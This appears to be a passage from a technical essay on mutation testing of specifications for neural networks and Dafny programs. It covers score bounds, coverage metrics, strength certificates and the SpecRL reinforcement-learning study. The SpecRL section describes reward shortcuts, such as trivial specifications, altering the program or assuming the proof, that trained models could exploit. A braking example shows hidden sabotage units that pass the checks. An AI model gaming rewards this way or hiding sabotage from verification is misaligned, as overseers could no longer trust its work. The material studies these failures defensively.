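If a property concerns one input at a time, an engineer can confirm this without trusting the verifier, by running both networks on the witness and checking each output against the property. *DafnyCert* stores the equivalent evidence for a program in a file that anyone can recheck with Dafny, so it doesn't matter who or what found the mutant. A language-model agent wrote 336 of the dataset's certificates and corrected the 57 that the checker rejected at the first attempt.

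To show that the specification has a gap, someone must also judge that one of the two behaviours is unacceptable. That judgement may be wrong, but others can examine it because it concerns a specific case.

A killed mutant shows only that the specification rules out that one network. Whether many kills show anything more depends on how the engineer chose the mutants.

### What a score of 100% means

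A set of checks is adequate relative to a set of alternatives if it rejects every alternative that behaves differently from the original. A mutation score of 100% means only that the specification is adequate relative to the mutants.

Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) describe testing as a way to prove, or give probabilistic evidence, that two programs are equivalent by comparing their outputs on examples. They link this to the first of two notions of correctness that Budd and Angluin discussed in 1982. In practice, an engineer who claims a mutation score of 100% has to show that every surviving mutant is equivalent to the original. For a network with several hidden layers, that may be harder than finding tests that kill the other mutants.

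The choice of mutants most affects what a mutation score can guarantee. Suppose a tool's operators can produce only mutants A and B of the braking network. φ1 kills A, and φ2, which limits braking beyond 60 metres, kills B. The score is 2/2, but neither property restricts the output between 10 and 60 metres, so a network that released the brakes completely at 15 metres could satisfy both.

A mutation score also counts every kill equally. Mutant A brakes less than the original at every distance up to 50 metres, but it violates φ1 only between 7.5 and 10 metres. Groce and colleagues suggest asking how thoroughly a check kills a mutant. If two checks kill the same mutant, the one that lets fewer of its runs pass is arguably better. By this standard, adding φ3, which requires an output of at least 0.3 between 20 and 30 metres, makes the specification better at detecting A, even though φ1 already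 kills it.

A score of 100% also doesn't mark a natural boundary between strong and weak specifications. DafnyCert tested the rule that a specification is strong if it kills every mutant on the 324 hard cases described earlier. The rule scored 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A threshold of 83% would have scored 0.70, but DafnyCert chose that threshold using the correct answers, so it may not work elsewhere.

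### A bound for randomly drawn mutants

An engineer who draws mutants at random can say something about the mutants nobody tested. Suppose a tool draws them from a fixed distribution, for example by adding Gaussian noise to a random 1% of the weights. Let p be the share of that distribution that would survive the specification. If the tool draws n mutants independently, the probability that the specification kills all of them is

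(1 − p)ⁿ

The probability of a perfect result is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and lower when p is larger. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this p is close to 3/n. After killing all n mutants, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of the distribution survives. With 300 mutants the limit is about 1%, as it was for 300 agent conversations without a violation.

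The confidence level is a property of the testing procedure. If a specification lets through more than 3/n of the distribution, it has at most a 5% chance of getting a perfect result, which would lead to a false claim.

The calculation is valid only if the mutants are counted correctly and drawn independently. Equivalent mutants always survive, so the engineer has to exclude them from n. A timeout might hide a survivor, and one survivor among 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the 300 mutants consist of ten training mutations with 30 retrained networks each, and the networks in each group always get the same verdict, there are only ten independent draws, and the limit is 26%.

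The easiest mistake is to reuse the mutants. An engineer who finds three survivors among 300, adds properties to kill them and reruns the same 300 will get a perfect score. The 1% bound on the survival rate no longer applies, because the engineer wrote the new properties to fit those mutants. Supporting that bound takes 300 new mutants, which is 18 hours of checking at the verification competition's 3.6 minutes per check. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 mutants and seven and a half days.

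Even a correct bound covers only the distribution that the mutants came from. Suppose someone sabotages the braking network by adding three hidden units that contribute

−4·ReLU(d − 2.9) + 8·ReLU(d − 3) − 4·ReLU(d − 3.1)

The sum is zero except between 29 and 31 metres. At 30 metres it is −0.4, which cancels the original output of 0.4, so the car doesn't brake. The sabotaged network satisfies φ1 and φ2. No operator that only adjusts existing weights and biases could have produced it, because the graph of a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units can bend at most twice, and the sabotaged network's graph bends four times. A tool limited to such operators could report 300 kills out of 300, and the 1% limit would be correct but wouldn't cover the sabotage.

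The bound can carry over to real faults if their distribution is close enough to that of the mutants. Suppose no altered network is more than c times as likely to arise from a real fault as from the mutation tool. Then the share of real faults that survive is at most c times the share of mutants that survive. With c = 10 and 300 kills, the limit for real faults would be 10%. No value of c works for the sabotaged network, because the tool can never produce it. The realism studies in the previous section don't estimate c, because they compare how mutants and faults behave on test inputs, not how likely each one is.

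### Mutations of the system and of the specification

Hardware engineers met the same problem when they began to prove properties of circuits. In testing, a part of the design is covered if a test activates it. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* explains that this measure is of little use for proofs, because a model checker visits every reachable part of the design. Some researchers therefore used mutation to define coverage, counting a state as covered if changing the value of a variable there makes the specification fail. Similarly, a network verifier may take every weight into account even if the property hardly constrains what the weight does.

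*A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) treats two checks on a specification as kinds of mutation. A coverage check changes the circuit and tests whether it still satisfies the specification. A vacuity check changes part of the specification and tests whether the circuit satisfies the new version. If it does, that part did not affect the original result. This sense of vacuity is broader than DafnyCert's, in which a specification is vacuous only if no input meets its condition.

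Kupferman and colleagues also prove relations and orders among mutations of finite-state systems, and use them to improve specifications. The braking network can illustrate how an order helps. Lowering the first unit's bias never raises the output at any distance, and φ1 sets a lower limit on the output. So if φ1 kills one such mutant, it must kill every mutant with a lower bias.

Lowering the bias from 0.9 to 0.85 reduces the lowest output in the first 10 metres from 0.7, which just satisfies φ1, to 0.65, which violates it. A tool could generate a hundred mutants with biases below 0.85 and add a hundred kills to the score, but a single verifier run at 0.85 is enough to determine the verdict on all of them. An engineer who knows that lower biases give lower outputs can skip these mutants and look for survivors elsewhere. This reasoning works only if increasing the size of the mutation can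 change the verdict in just one direction, which is often not true for local robustness.

### Coverage measured from a proof

Running a verifier on hundreds of mutants takes time, so some researchers measure coverage using the proof for the original system instead. An inductive validity core is a minimal set of a model's equations that is enough to prove a property. An equation outside every core is never needed to prove the property, so the specification may not constrain what it does.

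A property can have several cores. *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking*, by Todorov, Taha and Boulanger, gives a small example in which L2 is defined as true, L3 as "not L2" and L1 as "L2 or L3". The property that L1 is always true can be proved from the equations for L1 and L2 or from those for L1 and L3, so only the equation for L1 belongs to every core. If the equations are deleted one at a time, the property still holds without the one for L2 or the one for L3, but fails without the one for L1. Deletion, the simplest mutation operator, therefore identifies exactly which equations every proof needs.

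Cores show whether a proof uses an equation but not how much of the equation matters. Todorov and colleagues demonstrate this with a model with two inputs, a₁ and a₂. One equation checks whether a₁ is positive. A second sets the output to a₁ if a₁ is positive or a₂ is negative, and to a₂ otherwise. They made 22 mutants and added properties one at a time.

| Property added | Both equations in the core? | Mutants killed |
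|---|---|---|
| The output equals a₁ or a₂ | No | 5 of 22 |
| If a₁ is positive, the output is a₁ | Yes | 14 of 22 |
| If a₂ is negative, the output is a₁ | Yes | 16 of 22 |
| If a₁ is not positive and a₂ is not negative, the output is a₂ | Yes | 22 of 22 |

Once the second property is added, coverage measured from the core is already complete, but a mutant that always returns a₁ still passes. The last three properties together determine the output for every pair of inputs, so in this case the specification with the perfect score is complete. An engineer can tell this by reading the properties, but not from the 22 kills.

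DafnyCert found the same weakness on a larger scale when it compared its results with those of ProofPulse, a tool that classifies a specification as strong if the proof uses every line of the program. Of the 805 specifications that ProofPulse classified as strong, 393 were weak.

Coverage from proofs is likely to mislead even more for neural networks. A line in a program often handles one particular case, so a line that no proof uses can reveal a case missing from the specification. But a network uses the same weights for nearly all inputs. Any proof of φ1 needs the first unit's weight and bias, so this method would count both as covered, although φ1 restricts only the first 10 metres. Local robustness around one photograph could depend on most of an image classifier's weights without restricting the classifier's outputs for other photographs.

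### Why strength certificates rarely suit networks

DafnyCert's strength certificate proves that a specification allows only one output for each input. The proof doesn't depend on the method's code, so it covers every possible implementation and shows that the specification is adequate relative to all alternatives.

A failed proof doesn't show that the specification is weak. For 72 strong specifications in the dataset, Dafny needed extra hints, typically about 32 lines, before it could complete the proof.

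Almost all neural network properties are weak by design, so they have no strength certificate. The method also assumes that the system always gives the same output for the same input, which rules out language-model agents that sample their words at random.

An engineer could instead calculate the range of outputs that the specification allows at each input. Suppose the car treats any output above 1 as full braking and any output below 0 as none. φ1 and φ2 then allow a range of 0.3 in the first 10 metres, 0.1 beyond 60 metres and the full range of 1 in between. This calculation needs no mutants, and it shows that the specification allows any level of braking between 10 and 60 metres, which the score of 2/2 did not show.

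This calculation works well here because the network has one input and one output. For an image classifier with robustness properties, it would only show that nearly every possible image is unconstrained, which the engineer already knows.

### Errors that the original and the specification share

Suppose a car needs to brake at 0.9 or more for any obstacle within 10 metres, but an outdated table of stopping distances lists 0.7 as enough. The engineers used the table to label the training data and to write φ1. The original network brakes at 0.8 for an obstacle 10 metres away, and the verifier proves that it satisfies φ1. φ1 still kills mutant A, and the score does not show that the network and φ1 are both wrong.

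A surviving mutant can be better than the original, as in the wet-road example. With a bias of 1.1, the network would brake at 0.9 or more throughout the first 10 metres, but an engineer who judges it by the same table may add a property to forbid it. Only evidence from outside the network and the specification, such as a measurement of the car's stopping distance, would reveal the error.

Even a strength certificate can't detect a wrong requirement. Human annotators had labelled one specification in DafnyCert's dataset as weak, but DafnyCert proved that it was strong. The specification did fix a single output for every input, but not the output that the task description required, so the annotators were right that it failed to capture the task.

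### The score as a target

A team that reports a mutation score will probably try to raise it, so it matters whether a higher score goes with better fault detection. The best evidence concerns tests for ordinary programs. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) studied 70 real faults in four C programs and 231 in five Java programs. They pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and randomly drew many test suites from the pool.

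Papadakis and colleagues found that test suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults. But a larger suite tends to kill more mutants and find more faults because it contains more tests. When they compared suites of the same size, the correlation became weak. They attribute this partly to noise, because fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so most kills had little to do with finding those faults. Still, the suites with the highest scores detected significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

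Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, reject the way this study controlled for size. Developers often write one test for each function or use case, so a suite's score normally grows with its size. Earlier work had found that large suites with low scores and small suites with high scores could not be achieved in practice. Chen and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to draw suites of a fixed size at random. Their group includes René Just, whose 2014 study found a stronger correlation without controlling for size.

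The dispute is about how to measure the relationship, and it doesn't much weaken the practical case for killing mutants. A team that writes tests to kill the remaining mutants will probably find more faults. But if one suite scores 85% and another scores 80%, the difference is poor evidence that the first suite is better.

Strictness in a specification plays a similar role to size in a test suite. A stricter specification kills more mutants and rejects more faulty networks, whatever its quality. But an added requirement can also rule out a good network, whereas an added test with the right answer never causes a correct program to fail. In the braking example, the property that required every output to stay within 0.01 of the original's had the highest score, yet it would have blocked every improvement.

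In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a score closely related to the mutation score becomes a training target. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. In this method, a model produces several attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Half of the maximum reward depends on how many wrong outputs the specification rejects.

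To create wrong outputs, the method runs the program on an input, records the result and replaces it with a different one. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, the input (3, 1, 4, 1, 5) gives 5, and the altered results include 3, 14 and 100. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. Mutating the program's outputs instead of its code avoids equivalent mutants, because the program always gives the same output for the same input and so could never produce the altered one for that input.

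An attempt earns the other half of the reward in stages: 0.05 if it produces usable code, 0.15 if the code compiles and 0.30 if Dafny proves that the program satisfies the specification. Only attempts that pass all three stages can earn anything for rejecting wrong outputs.

Huang and colleagues gave zero to trivial specifications. A specification that requires nothing passes the first three stages and would otherwise earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that fails verification earns only 0.20. To block other shortcuts, they also gave zero to attempts that changed the program or told Dafny to assume what it should have proved.

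The results support using a graded score as a training signal. On 232 programs not used in training, the largest model's specifications rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs, up from 18.2% before this training. The share of attempts that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. The share provably at least as strong as the dataset's own specification, a measure that doesn't use the altered outputs, also rose, from 2.9% to 5.9%. This suggests that the model had learned more than how to satisfy one kind of test, though most of its attempts still failed.

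One program in the study searches a list for an item with a given name. The dataset's specification requires a matching item to exist if the program reports a match, but it requires nothing if the program reports no match, so it rejected only two of eight wrong results. A model trained with an all-or-nothing reward for matching or exceeding that specification added a requirement about the first item in the list. This was enough to get the full reward, though the new specification rejected only five of the wrong results. The model trained on the share of rejected outputs could still increase its reward by rejecting more, and it wrote a specification that covered the whole list and rejected all eight.

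The study also shows that a higher score does not always mean better specifications. Huang and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the verification stage. Its specifications rejected 29.4% of the wrong outputs, compared with 22.2% under the full reward, but Dafny could verify fewer of the specifications than before any reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, a specification that no output can meet rejects every wrong output and the right one too. A mutation score excludes this case because a mutant counts as killed only if the original satisfies the specification.

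Even with all the safeguards, the reward treats the existing program as correct, so a specification that faithfully describes a bug gets the maximum score. Each program in the main evaluation also has only about 12 or 13 altered outputs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting them all doesn't prove a specification accurate. If 12 of them were independent random draws, rejecting all 12 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the specification accepts at most about 22% of similar wrong outputs.

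To apply this reward to neural networks, someone would first have to decide which altered outputs are wrong, because an output of 0.35 instead of 0.4 may be acceptable.

A specification written or repaired using one set of mutants should also be scored on mutants from different operators. Reusing a benchmark may have inflated one result in *DafnyCert*. Its team designed four of the 12 selected operators after studying that benchmark. The full set found witnesses for 98.0% of the benchmark's weak specifications, compared with 91.6% in the separate test described earlier. The team therefore doesn't treat the higher figure as evidence that the operators work equally well elsewhere.
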